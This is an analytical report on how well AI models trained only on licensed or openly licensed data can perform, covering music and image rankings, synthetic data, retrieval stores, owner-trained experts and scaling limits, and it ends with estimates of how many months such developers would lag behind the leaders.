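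### Licensed music at the top of a ranking

Music has the strongest result for a model trained on licensed works. MusicRadar reports that Suno trained its earlier song generators on tens of millions of songs, many of them copyrighted. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* lists the sources of the music and lyrics Suno copied. After settling a lawsuit with Warner, Suno retired those models in September 2026 and replaced them with v6, which it trained from scratch. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 on music licensed from partners and data from users, but used nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing over the earlier models.

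v6 is first of 13 models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a ranking of songs with singing, with 1144 points. Google's Lyria 3.5 has 1051, and Eleven Music v2.5 is seventh with 1016. ElevenLabs, which makes Eleven Music, trains only on licensed catalogues, according to Sacra's *Licensed Catalogs Versus Suno*. At those ratings, v6 should win about two thirds of votes against Eleven Music, so two developers with broadly similar data rules can produce models with very different ratings.

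It is not known whether v6 would have been even better with its predecessors' data. V5.5, the last of the old models, isn't in the vocal ranking, and v6 wasn't in Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* in late September, where V5.5 was second with 1171 points. Seven other models appear in both rankings. Relative to six of them, v6 rated better in the vocal ranking than V5.5 did in the instrumental one. This weakly suggests that Suno lost little by changing its data, but the rankings used different listeners, and a model can be better at singing than at instrumental music.

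Suno also had data on users' preferences that a new company couldn't get by signing the same contracts. It generates two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. More than 100 million people have used the service, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), and Suno used what it learned from them in v6. It learned much of this while running models trained on scraped music. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, credits such tuning and technical advances with much of the improvement. If he is right, v6's first place suggests that licensed recordings are good enough, but it is weak evidence that a developer could have reached the same quality by training only on consented or openly licensed data from the start.

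Suno says the user data consists of preferences, not uploaded audio. Its terms of service would also allow it to train on songs its models generated, including those from the retired models. Brody declined to give Engadget specifics about how the new models work, so outsiders can't rule out that they were trained on such songs.

A contract with a label doesn't guarantee that its musicians consented. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Warner decided which music to hand over. Musicians who distribute through Believe, another partner, can choose whether to participate. Catalogues are cheap to license in bulk partly because one company can agree on behalf of thousands of people, some of whom might have refused.

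### What a preference vote can miss

A licensed collection may deliberately leave out things people ask for, such as pictures of Elsa from *Frozen* or paintings in a living artist's style. Blind votes reveal that gap only if the prompts include such requests. The CommonCanvas paper shows that Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa when asked for her by name, but the small commercial CommonCanvas model didn't. CommonCanvas was also worse at drawing celebrities, though it could draw some well-known public figures.

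Captions, as well as licences, can keep a model from learning a character by name. BLIP-2 captioned a Creative Commons picture of Snoopy from Wikipedia without naming him, so a model couldn't learn the name from that pair. Training on openly licensed images also doesn't exclude every protected character. Given a prompt for an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora, CommonCanvas could still produce something like Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. A photographer can license a snapshot of someone in costume without owning the character, and the model still learns from the costume. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites such cases as a reason to control a model's outputs rather than rely on the choice of training data.

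Customers may notice less of a difference than these examples suggest, because other developers block some of the same requests. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measures how often mainstream image generators refuse prompts for protected material, and Suno blocks requests to imitate a known artist or song. But blocking a name doesn't remove what the model has learned. A user can often describe an artist's style without naming the artist, and a model trained on the artist's work is better able to reproduce that style.

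Styles left out of an image model's training data may be fairly easy to add back with permission. *Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that a third of the images in one LAION collection used to train Stable Diffusion contain artwork. It trained a model on photographs filtered so that only about 0.7% contained art, then taught the model styles from a few examples each. Artists who wanted to take part would need to supply only a handful of works, and others could stay out.

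An image model's ability to depict recent objects and events depends on how current its licensed collection is. The CommonCanvas photographs were about ten years old when the paper appeared, so they showed few recent phones or cars. Adobe was still collecting images for Firefly Image Model 5 in September 2025, a month before its release. A stock library that photographers keep adding to can show what streets and offices look like now, but a picture of last week's election would have to come from a news agency.

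## Can synthetic data, retrieval or late additions close the gap?

The image model in *Opt-In Art* learned artistic styles from a few examples after its main training had finished. Developers of language models have tried similar ways to make up for the text that a permission rule excludes. They have used other AI models to write new training text, let models retrieve text from a store of documents, added components that data owners train themselves, and trained models on problems whose answers software can check.

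The Comma models do well at programming but poorly at everyday common sense, so a remedy that improves only mathematics and code would not close the largest part of the gap.

### Training text written by other models

Openly licensed text contains relatively few problems with every step of the solution written out. An AI model can write millions of them cheaply, and a smaller model trained on them learns to write out such steps itself. Developers usually save this material for post-training. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) uses it in pretraining instead. Its 211-billion-token corpus combines public-domain and permissively licensed text with a large amount of AI-written instructions, reasoning and mathematics.

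The team trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, changing only the corpus. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, MBPP contains small programming tasks, and IFEval contains requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last row shows SmolLM2, a finished model of the same size.

| Trained on | Training tokens | GSM8K | MBPP | IFEval |
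|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 53 | 38 | 19 |
| Comma dataset | 300 billion | 6 | 22 | 19 |
| Common Corpus | 300 billion | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| DCLM (web text) | 300 billion | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ (web and AI-written text) | 300 billion | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| SmolLM2's own mixture | 11 trillion | 31 | 35 | 18 |

To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues trained three more models on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the full mixture solved 47% of the GSM8K problems. The one trained without the web pages solved 41%, and the one trained without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data solved only 3%. Removing that data also cut the MBPP score from 34% to 14%, but raised the IFEval score from 14% to 19%. The worked problems evidently taught the model to do arithmetic and write short programs, but didn't make it better at following instructions in general.

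Nemotron-CC-HQ also contains AI-written text, yet the model trained on it could barely do arithmetic. So the gain depends on what the AI-written text is about.

The web corpora Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM had the highest averages across ten general tests, though MixtureVitae overtook FineWeb-Edu and came close to DCLM towards the end of the 300-billion-token run. MixtureVitae led on MMLU until about 260 billion tokens, when Nemotron-CC-HQ passed it. Nguyen and colleagues list MMLU, both ARC sets and BoolQ as the tests on which MixtureVitae beats the other permissive corpora, but not HellaSwag or PIQA, which account for most of Comma's deficit.

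### How much the arithmetic score proves

MixtureVitae includes the GSM8K training questions, which the test's makers publish for training, and several large collections of similar problems. Its model was therefore trained on the exact type of question in the test, while the models trained on DCLM and the other web corpora mostly were not.

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the corpus contained test questions. They searched it for runs of 13 words that also appear in a test question, ignoring common words, and removed every question with a match from the test. The GSM8K score was 54% on the remaining 1,235 questions, compared with 53% on all 1,319. On MBPP, they removed a third of the problems and the score stayed at 38%. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a search for exact runs of words would miss a test question that another model had reworded.

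The bigger problem is that a developer who ignores licences can add the same worked problems to web text, as developers now routinely do. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe Soofi S, a model pretrained on about 27 trillion tokens. Its training data combined web pages with instruction, reasoning, code and mathematics data from the start, and its developers increased the share of the skill-building material after 20 trillion tokens. The model's prediction error dropped sharply at that point, which they attribute to the change of data, though some of the drop may only mean that the new text was easier to predict. They report that Soofi S beats every other fully open model they tested in English and German, including the 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

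The MixtureVitae experiment shows that a small model can learn arithmetic without broad web scraping. It gives little evidence about how much capability developers lose by training only on consented or openly licensed data, because developers who scrape the web can use the same worked problems. A fair test would add those problems to both DCLM and the Comma dataset and compare the results.

### Sources that rest on an argument instead of a licence

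About 11 billion of MixtureVitae's tokens, or 5%, come from the websites of governments other than the US federal government. Many of these pages are neither in the public domain nor openly licensed. To use them, Nguyen and colleagues rely on the EU's text-and-data-mining exception and on fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They argue that governments publish such pages for everyone to read and don't make money from them, which may well be a good legal argument but doesn't mean the governments gave permission.

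The corpus also includes 27 billion tokens of code from The Stack, whose compilers looked for a permissive licence in each project's main folder. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a project can contain files that someone else wrote under other terms. They found some of the web pages by searching for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and discarding pages with restrictive wording. Kandpal and colleagues checked the domains found by a similar search, and only about half passed.

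Removing the government pages would probably change the arithmetic score very little, because removing all the web pages had only a small effect. Most of that score depends on the AI-written text, and it is harder to determine whether that text comes with permission.

### Whose permission comes with AI-written text?

Nguyen and colleagues require AI-written text to come from a model that is in the public domain or permissively licensed, and to start from prompts or passages that are too. One of their sources, MetaMathQA, fits this rule badly. It is a collection of GSM8K and competition problems rewritten with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which has no open licence.

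The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most companies selling access to a language model contractually forbid customers to train competing models on its output. These contracts matter separately from copyright. The survey advises developers to check the licence of a model that generates text as carefully as that of the human text its output replaces.

Even when developers comply fully with the terms of the model that generates their synthetic data, they usually lack permission from the people whose web pages that model was trained on. An Apache licence gives permission only from the company that built the model. Kandpal and colleagues left text generated by such models out of the Common Pile because its legal status is unsettled.

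Van Oort and colleagues take a middle position in the GPT-NL corpus, letting a model translate or rephrase a permitted source but not write a new article from what it has learned. For example, a script turned the Wikidata entry for the Dutch king's title into a stiff sentence, and Microsoft's openly licensed Phi-4 model made thousands of such sentences more readable. Every fact then has a lawful source, and little of Phi-4's own training text is likely to end up in the corpus. Some of MixtureVitae's material would break this rule, such as the Magpie collection, in which models wrote both the requests and the answers from scratch.

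The case for counting AI-written text as permitted is strongest for mathematics. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the rules of arithmetic, and a word problem about pencils can't be traced to any one writer. Similarly, a teacher who learned from copyrighted textbooks can license the exercises she writes. But a blogger who objects to AI companies building products from his work has the same grievance whether a company trains on his posts or on the output of a model trained on them.

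Which argument is better depends on whether the rule is meant to keep protected passages out of a model or to give authors a say in whether AI developers benefit from their work. Text that another model wrote from permitted sources mostly achieves the first aim but does nothing for the second. MixtureVitae also can't show that permitted human text is enough to train a capable model, because the models that wrote its exercises probably got much of their ability from unlicensed text.

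A rule that accepted all AI-written text would also be easy to evade. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model reword protected documents, train only on the reworded versions, and deny having used the originals. The usual tests for unauthorised training look for a difference between how a model responds to documents it was trained on and how it responds to other documents. That difference disappears when the model was trained only on paraphrases. Outsiders seldom know how a developer prepared its data, so they would have trouble proving that it used the originals.

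Ordinary programs are a cleaner source of synthetic data. Part of MixtureVitae's mathematics data comes from scripts that, without a language model, insert random numbers into templates and print the solution step by step. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such problems will handle new numbers but may fail if a third student is added to a story about two. They didn't measure how much of the arithmetic score the scripts alone would produce.

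### Looking things up in a removable store

A model can use a document it wasn't trained on. Min and colleagues built SILO in 2023 by training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software, then connecting it to a separate store of text. The store holds up to a billion tokens of any text, including copyrighted books and news, and the model retrieves from it while generating.

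For every position in the stored text, the store holds a list of numbers that summarises the preceding words, together with the token that came next. When SILO is about to write a token, it finds the stored positions whose preceding words most resemble the current text and counts which tokens followed them. It then averages this evidence with the model's own prediction. If *x* is the text so far and *y* a possible next token, the combined probability is

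*P*(*y* | *x*) = λ *P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) + (1 − λ) *P*<sub>store</sub>(*y* | *x*),

where λ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. In one test on a Harry Potter novel, the next word was "Azkaban", the name of the wizards' prison. The closest match in the store was a passage from an earlier book in the series that continued with the same word.

Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size and training budget trained on the Pile, which is mostly unlicensed. They tested both models on eight kinds of text that SILO's training data covered poorly or not at all. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, for six of them. A figure above 100% in the last column means SILO did better than Pythia.

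| Test text | SILO without store | SILO with store | Pythia | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 91% |

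Clinical notes, news and emails raise the 91% average a lot, probably because people reuse whole phrases in them and a store is good at finding repetition. Across the other five kinds of text, the store closed about 55% of the gap. It helped least with books, where sentences rarely repeat earlier ones.

The setup also favoured SILO. Min and colleagues built a separate store for each test from text of the same kind, so a store of emails helped to predict emails. A general-purpose assistant would have to search all kinds of text at once. Pythia also improved when they gave it a store, and then beat SILO. Retrieval therefore narrows the gap between a permission-only model and a web-scraped one only if the web-scraped model doesn't use it.

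Retrieval from a datastore of 410 million tokens also slowed SILO's output from about 1,830 tokens per second to 32, though the test machine had an unusually slow disk.

Min and colleagues also tried the simpler method that chatbots with web search now use, which is to find a relevant passage and put it before the model's input. This was much faster but closed only 27% of the gap. Larger models with post-training use such passages far better than SILO's small model could, so the method would probably close more of the gap for today's systems.

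A model must still be able to understand what it retrieves. When Min and colleagues replaced SILO's language model with Pythia and kept the same search method, the results improved a lot. Replacing only the part that searches the datastore made little difference. GPT-NL also did much worse than Llama 3.1 even when given the relevant text. A search can supply last week's election result to a model trained only on patents and court rulings. It is less likely to supply a general sense of how ordinary situations unfold, because users rarely state the assumptions that a search would need to look for.

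Min and colleagues acknowledge that a developer using SILO may still need permission to put copyrighted work in the store. But the store makes removal simple, because a deleted document can't affect any later answer. SILO's average perplexity on a Harry Potter book was 12.9 with the other six books in the store and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store.

Being able to remove their text this way could make owners more willing to sell access. A newspaper might refuse to license its archive for training, which can't be reversed, but agree to put it in a retrieval store and withdraw it when the contract ends. Min and colleagues suggest that owners could be paid each time their text contributes to an answer, since the system can trace which stored passages it used.

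### Components that data owners train themselves

Several members of the SILO team later applied the idea of removal to the model's parameters. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for data owners to contribute to a model without handing over their data. It uses a mixture of experts, a common design in which a small router selects which of the model's parallel components, called experts, process each token.

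The developer first trains a public model and gives every data owner a copy. Each owner adds a second expert to the copy and trains only that expert and its router entry. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same public model, the developer can later combine experts whose owners have never exchanged data. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its router entry. None of the remaining parameters were trained on the owner's data, so the removal is complete, at least for copies of the model the developer controls.

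Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter public model on 1 trillion tokens of web text, then trained seven experts on 50 billion tokens each. The experts covered news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 11 groups of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

Those averages imply an improvement of 24%, although Shi and colleagues describe it as 41%. More than half of the improvement comes from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. The public model had learned almost nothing about either subject, and a developer limited to permitted data already has plenty of code. The more relevant gains are in kinds of text that permitted collections lack. The score for writing poems rose from 47.8 to 62.2, and the score for writing news rose from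 76.0 to 80.7. On nine multiple-choice tests that include HellaSwag and PIQA, the average rose by only 2.1 points.

Some of the improvement comes from size, since the combined model uses 20 billion parameters for each token and the public model uses 7 billion. A smaller version with four experts allows a fairer comparison, because Shi and colleagues also trained ordinary mixture-of-experts models on all the same data together.

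| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo with four experts | 47.8 |
| Ordinary model, same training compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary model, twice the training compute, all the data | 51.5 |

Training the experts separately therefore gives a score 3.7 points lower than training one model on all the data, though that model also used twice the compute. A data owner who would refuse an ordinary licence might accept this arrangement, in which case the developer gains far more from the added data than it loses by training the experts separately.

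Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. An ordinary late addition can't be undone this way. Fan and colleagues, for example, restored refused medical pages near the end of training, and they would have had to repeat that stage to remove what the models had learned from them.

Sharing an expert reveals a little of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never trained on them.

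FlexOlmo isn't a permission-only model, because its public part was trained on Common Crawl and most of the "closed" data came from public collections that the researchers treated as belonging to separate owners. A developer could instead start with a Comma model and invite newspapers, publishers and forums to add experts. This might not work as well, because every expert relies on the public model for general language and common sense, where Comma is weaker. It would also need contributors, and while a newspaper publisher can afford to train an expert on 50 billion tokens, the author of a recipe blog can't.

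### Practice on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times and software checks each result, for example by comparing the final number or running the program. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. People must supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but not worked solutions. The method also avoids part of the dispute over AI-written text, because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from the output of a model trained on scraped web text.

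The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 models. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone, using no worked examples, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Later that year, Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the human-written problems as well. In their system, Absolute Zero, a model writes programming puzzles, tries to solve them, and runs code to check the answers.

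Both projects started from models already pretrained on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Researchers disagree about how much the method depends on that pretraining. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models could solve at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions when allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem. This suggests that reinforcement training mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers at Nvidia replied that much longer reinforcement training produces solutions the original model never finds.

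Another 2025 result, however, suggests that gains measured on one family of models may not carry over to a model trained on patents, old books and government papers. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model had apparently picked up useful habits in pretraining that almost any reward would bring out.

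A permission-only model could probably get started with reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to reward. The model trained on the Comma dataset solved 6% of the GSM8K problems. If every problem were equally hard, it would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.94<sup>16</sup>) of solving a given problem at least once in 16 attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the model would succeed often on the easy ones and almost never on the hard ones, but a developer can begin with the easy ones. Applying the same reinforcement learning to Comma and to a web-scraped model with the same budget would show how much of the original gap remains.

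The need for human solutions has fallen a great deal in mathematics and programming, but developers still use enormous amounts of human text for everything else. Droste and colleagues pretrained Soofi S on 27 trillion tokens in 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek's report. A program can check a sum or a sorting routine, but no simple program can check whether a story is convincing, whether advice to a grieving friend is tactful, or whether a cake should cool before icing. Developers could have people judge such answers, but they would have to pay them. They could also use another AI model, but it would probably have learned about baking from the same recipe sites that the permission rule excludes.

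## How far behind the strongest models would a permission-only developer be?

Nobody has published a permission-only language model trained with close to as much compute as the strongest models. GPT-NL appears to be the largest permission-only model. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the second Comma model's took about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-NL's and 6,000 times as many as Comma's. Any estimate of how far a permission-only developer would be behind the strongest models is therefore extrapolated from much smaller models.

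### Comma against Qwen3

Kandpal and colleagues come closest to measuring this directly by reporting scores for Qwen3 8B, which has about as many parameters as Comma. The table shows Qwen3's lead over the second Comma model and over DeepSeek LLM, which had the same training budget as Comma but no restriction on its data.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Lead over Comma | Lead over DeepSeek LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
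| HumanEval | 94.5 | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| MMLU | 77.0 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| MBPP | 67.5 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| HellaSwag | 77.0 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| ARC, hard set | 57.2 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.8 | 4.6 | −1.2 |
| ARC, easy set | 74.5 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| SIQA | 55.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.4 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Average | 71.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 |

Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Comma, and its developers had newer methods. DeepSeek LLM, which trained on scraped web data but only as many tokens as Comma, trails Qwen3 by almost as much as Comma does, so about nine tenths of the average gap is not due to the permission requirement. Permission matters more on HellaSwag and PIQA, where a web-scraped model comes close to Qwen3's score after only 2 trillion tokens, and most of Comma's deficit remains when the models train on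 the same number of tokens.

Qwen3 8B is also a poor stand-in for the strongest models, since Grok 4's training took nearly 300 times as much compute. And the comparison can't show what Comma would score if it too were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which would take 78 passes through the filtered Common Pile.

### What repeated text is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on the same text repeatedly. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for hundreds of passes. A few passes worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

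After that, the returns shrink. In their model of the process, each repeat is worth about 94% of the one before. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives, to a close approximation,

*D′* = *U* + *U R*\* (1 − e<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>),

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant *R*\* came out at 15.39 when they fitted the formula to 182 of their runs. For small *R*, the formula reduces to *U*(1 + *R*), which means that repeated text is as good as new. As *R* grows, the exponential term vanishes and *D′* levels off at *U*(1 + *R*\*), or 16.4 times the unique text. A developer with 1 trillion unique tokens can therefore never get more out of them than 16.4 trillion fresh tokens would give.

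The next table applies the formula to that developer. The last column gives the effect of the shortage in equivalent compute for a model of fixed size.

| Fresh text to match (trillion tokens) | Passes needed over 1 trillion tokens | Compute-equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 57.6 | 3.6 |
| 17 | impossible | no finite value |

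So a claim such as "permission triples the compute needed" can be right at only one training budget. A developer who measured the effect at 4 trillion tokens would find that permission required 8% more compute, and might reasonably conclude that the problem was minor. At 17 trillion tokens, no amount of extra training would close the gap.

### The ceiling for the corpora that exist

A developer short of text can also train a larger model, but Muennighoff and colleagues found that this reaches a limit sooner than repeating the text does. Parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text lose value faster than extra passes, with constants of 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for passes. With both limits included, their formula for prediction error implies that a developer with *U* unique tokens can do no better than a web-scraped model trained on fresh text with about 29*U*<sup>2</sup> operations,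 however much compute the developer uses.

| Permitted text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Most it can be worth (trillions of fresh tokens) | Ceiling (operations) | Grok 4's compute divided by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, filtered | 0.46 | 7.5 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 |
| Common Corpus, English part | 0.97 | 16 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 18 |
| Common Corpus, all languages | 2.0 | 33 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 |

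The unique-token counts for Common Corpus come from Langlais and colleagues, who used software to identify languages. None of these corpora could supply 36 trillion unique tokens, the total for Qwen3, though that total may include repeats. Doubling the supply of unique text quadruples the ceiling, because more text also supports a larger model.

The compute ceiling depends less on the choice of formula than the token ceiling does. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a close variant of their formula, which fitted the same runs slightly better. It implies that text can be worth 96 times its unique size instead of 16, but that making models larger helps much less. The two changes nearly cancel, so the compute ceiling is about 28*U*<sup>2</sup>. Both formulas are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which no model had more than about 9 billion parameters and no run used more than 900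 billion training tokens.

### Training when compute is plentiful and text is scarce

The 2023 formula has a known flaw because it doesn't account for the harm that extra passes can do. A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including models trained for 44 passes, and left the runs they could identify as harmed out of the fit.

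*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the problem with 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, the error eventually rose with more passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) treats overfitting as a separate penalty and finds that it grows faster than the ratio of model size to unique text. The penalty would be largest for a developer trying to build a very large model from a small corpus. The ceilings in the table are therefore too high for a developer using ordinary settings.

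Better training methods change this considerably. Kim and colleagues increased weight decay, a constant pull on the parameters towards zero that makes memorising harder, to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. With both methods, they matched the performance that the standard recipe would have reached with 5.17 times as much text. Running several models at once is expensive for users, but they also trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

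In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues got a similar result. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe did best at about 10<sup>19</sup> operations and got worse beyond that. Their recipe kept improving up to 10<sup>20</sup> operations, where its perplexity was 14% below the earlier recipe's best.

If the factor of five held for large corpora, it would raise the filtered Common Pile's ceiling about 27-fold and cut the ratio of Grok 4's compute to that ceiling from 80 to 3. That is too optimistic, because Kim and colleagues measured their gain against a recipe that overfits, while the ratio of 80 is already based on the assumption of no overfitting. Their main experiments also used about 1/2,000 as much text as the filtered Common Pile, although they predict that the gain will persist with more.

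*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that getting the best out of repeated text can take a prohibitive number of sequential training steps, so a developer can't simply finish sooner by buying more chips. The paper's experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens.

Two other findings favour a developer with little text. Muennighoff and colleagues report that mixing in program code can effectively double the available text, even for tests that involve no programming, and permitted code is plentiful. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion models, which refine a whole passage, make better use of repeated text than models that write one token at a time.

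### From compute to months

A ratio of compute means little to someone choosing between products, but it can be turned into time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a data rule divides a developer's effective compute by *k*, and the leaders' effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the developer is behind by

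ln *k* / ln *g* years.

With *k* = 3 and *g* = 12, for instance, the delay is 1.10 / 2.48 = 0.44 years, or about five months.

The growth of training compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress is much harder to estimate.

- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that it reduces the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.1 a year, with most of the gain depending on training at large scale.
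- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 9 for the leading models, with a range from 3 to 40.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60. It looks at how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls, which is arguably the right measure for a developer who is trying to catch up.

The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though the newsletter warns that the evidence is shoddy. Multiplying by five for compute gives a *g* of about 50, with a plausible range from 10 to 250.

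For the same *k*, faster growth makes the delay shorter, so the delay alone can be misleading. A product four months behind is further behind in capability if its field grows 250-fold a year than if it grows tenfold.

### Low, middle and high estimates

No published source gives a value of *k* for a permission-only developer at the top of the field, so it has to be estimated from assumptions about two separate losses. One comes from having less text, and the other from the kind of text, which reduces capability even when there is plenty. Results from the Comma models suggest a factor of about 2 for the second loss, since matching Llama 2 on the non-coding tests would take a little under one doubling of the training tokens.

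The estimates below assume that the developer has as many chips and as much skill as the leaders. They also assume it is trying to match a model trained on scraped web data with as much compute as Grok 4.

| Estimate | *k* | Delay if *g* = 250 | Delay if *g* = 50 | Delay if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1.5 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Middle | 9 | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
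| High | 160 | 11 months | 16 months | 26 months |

**In the low case**, the developer has about 10 trillion unique tokens. A training run with Grok 4's compute, divided between model size and text in the usual proportion, would use about 40 trillion tokens, or four passes over that text. Four passes work nearly as well as the same amount of new text, so any gap would come from the kind of text, not the amount. Nobody has assembled 10 trillion tokens of permitted text, but the new training methods would have much the same effect if they made 2 trillion tokens as useful as 10 trillion.

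In the middle case, the developer uses all of Common Corpus, buys no data, and avoids overfitting. The shortage of text puts the developer behind by a factor of a little over 4, and the kind of text doubles that factor.

In the high estimate, the developer uses the stricter licence checks and heavy filtering of the Common Pile and gains nothing from the newer methods. This doubles the factor for the shortage from 80 to 160.

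The middle estimate seems the most plausible for a well-funded developer who relies on open licences, but it could be too low or too high. Common Corpus contains many old newspapers in several languages, so 2 trillion tokens of it are probably less useful for training than 2 trillion tokens of recent English. Better training methods would lower the figure.

For today's permission-only developers, money matters more than any of these factors. Grok 4 used 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-NL, a gap that amounts to 1.9 years when *g* is 50, even if the data are equally good.

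### Why the delay grows

Below the ceiling, a permission-only developer can make up for a shortage of data by using more compute for extra passes. Once it reaches the ceiling, more compute doesn't help, while the leaders' compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and *k* grows at the same rate. With *g* at 50, the delay grows by ln 5 / ln 50 = 0.41 years, or about five months, every year. The developer still improves, because better algorithms help it too.

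New permitted text slows this slippage slightly. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, which suggests the supply grows by roughly 15% a year. At that rate, the ceiling would rise by about a third each year, and the yearly slippage would fall from five months to four. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the gap to the strongest models at the end of 2026 is probably four or five months larger than the middle and high estimates.

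The gap should eventually stop widening, because the leaders will run short of text too. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by only 3% a year. When web-scraped models reach their own ceiling, *k* stops growing at the square of the ratio between the two supplies. If the leaders have ten times as much unique text, for example, *k* can't exceed 100, which is a lag of about 14 months at a *g* of 50. Human-written text would then matter less to everyone, and the lead would depend on whatever replaces it.

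### Licences, user data and post-training

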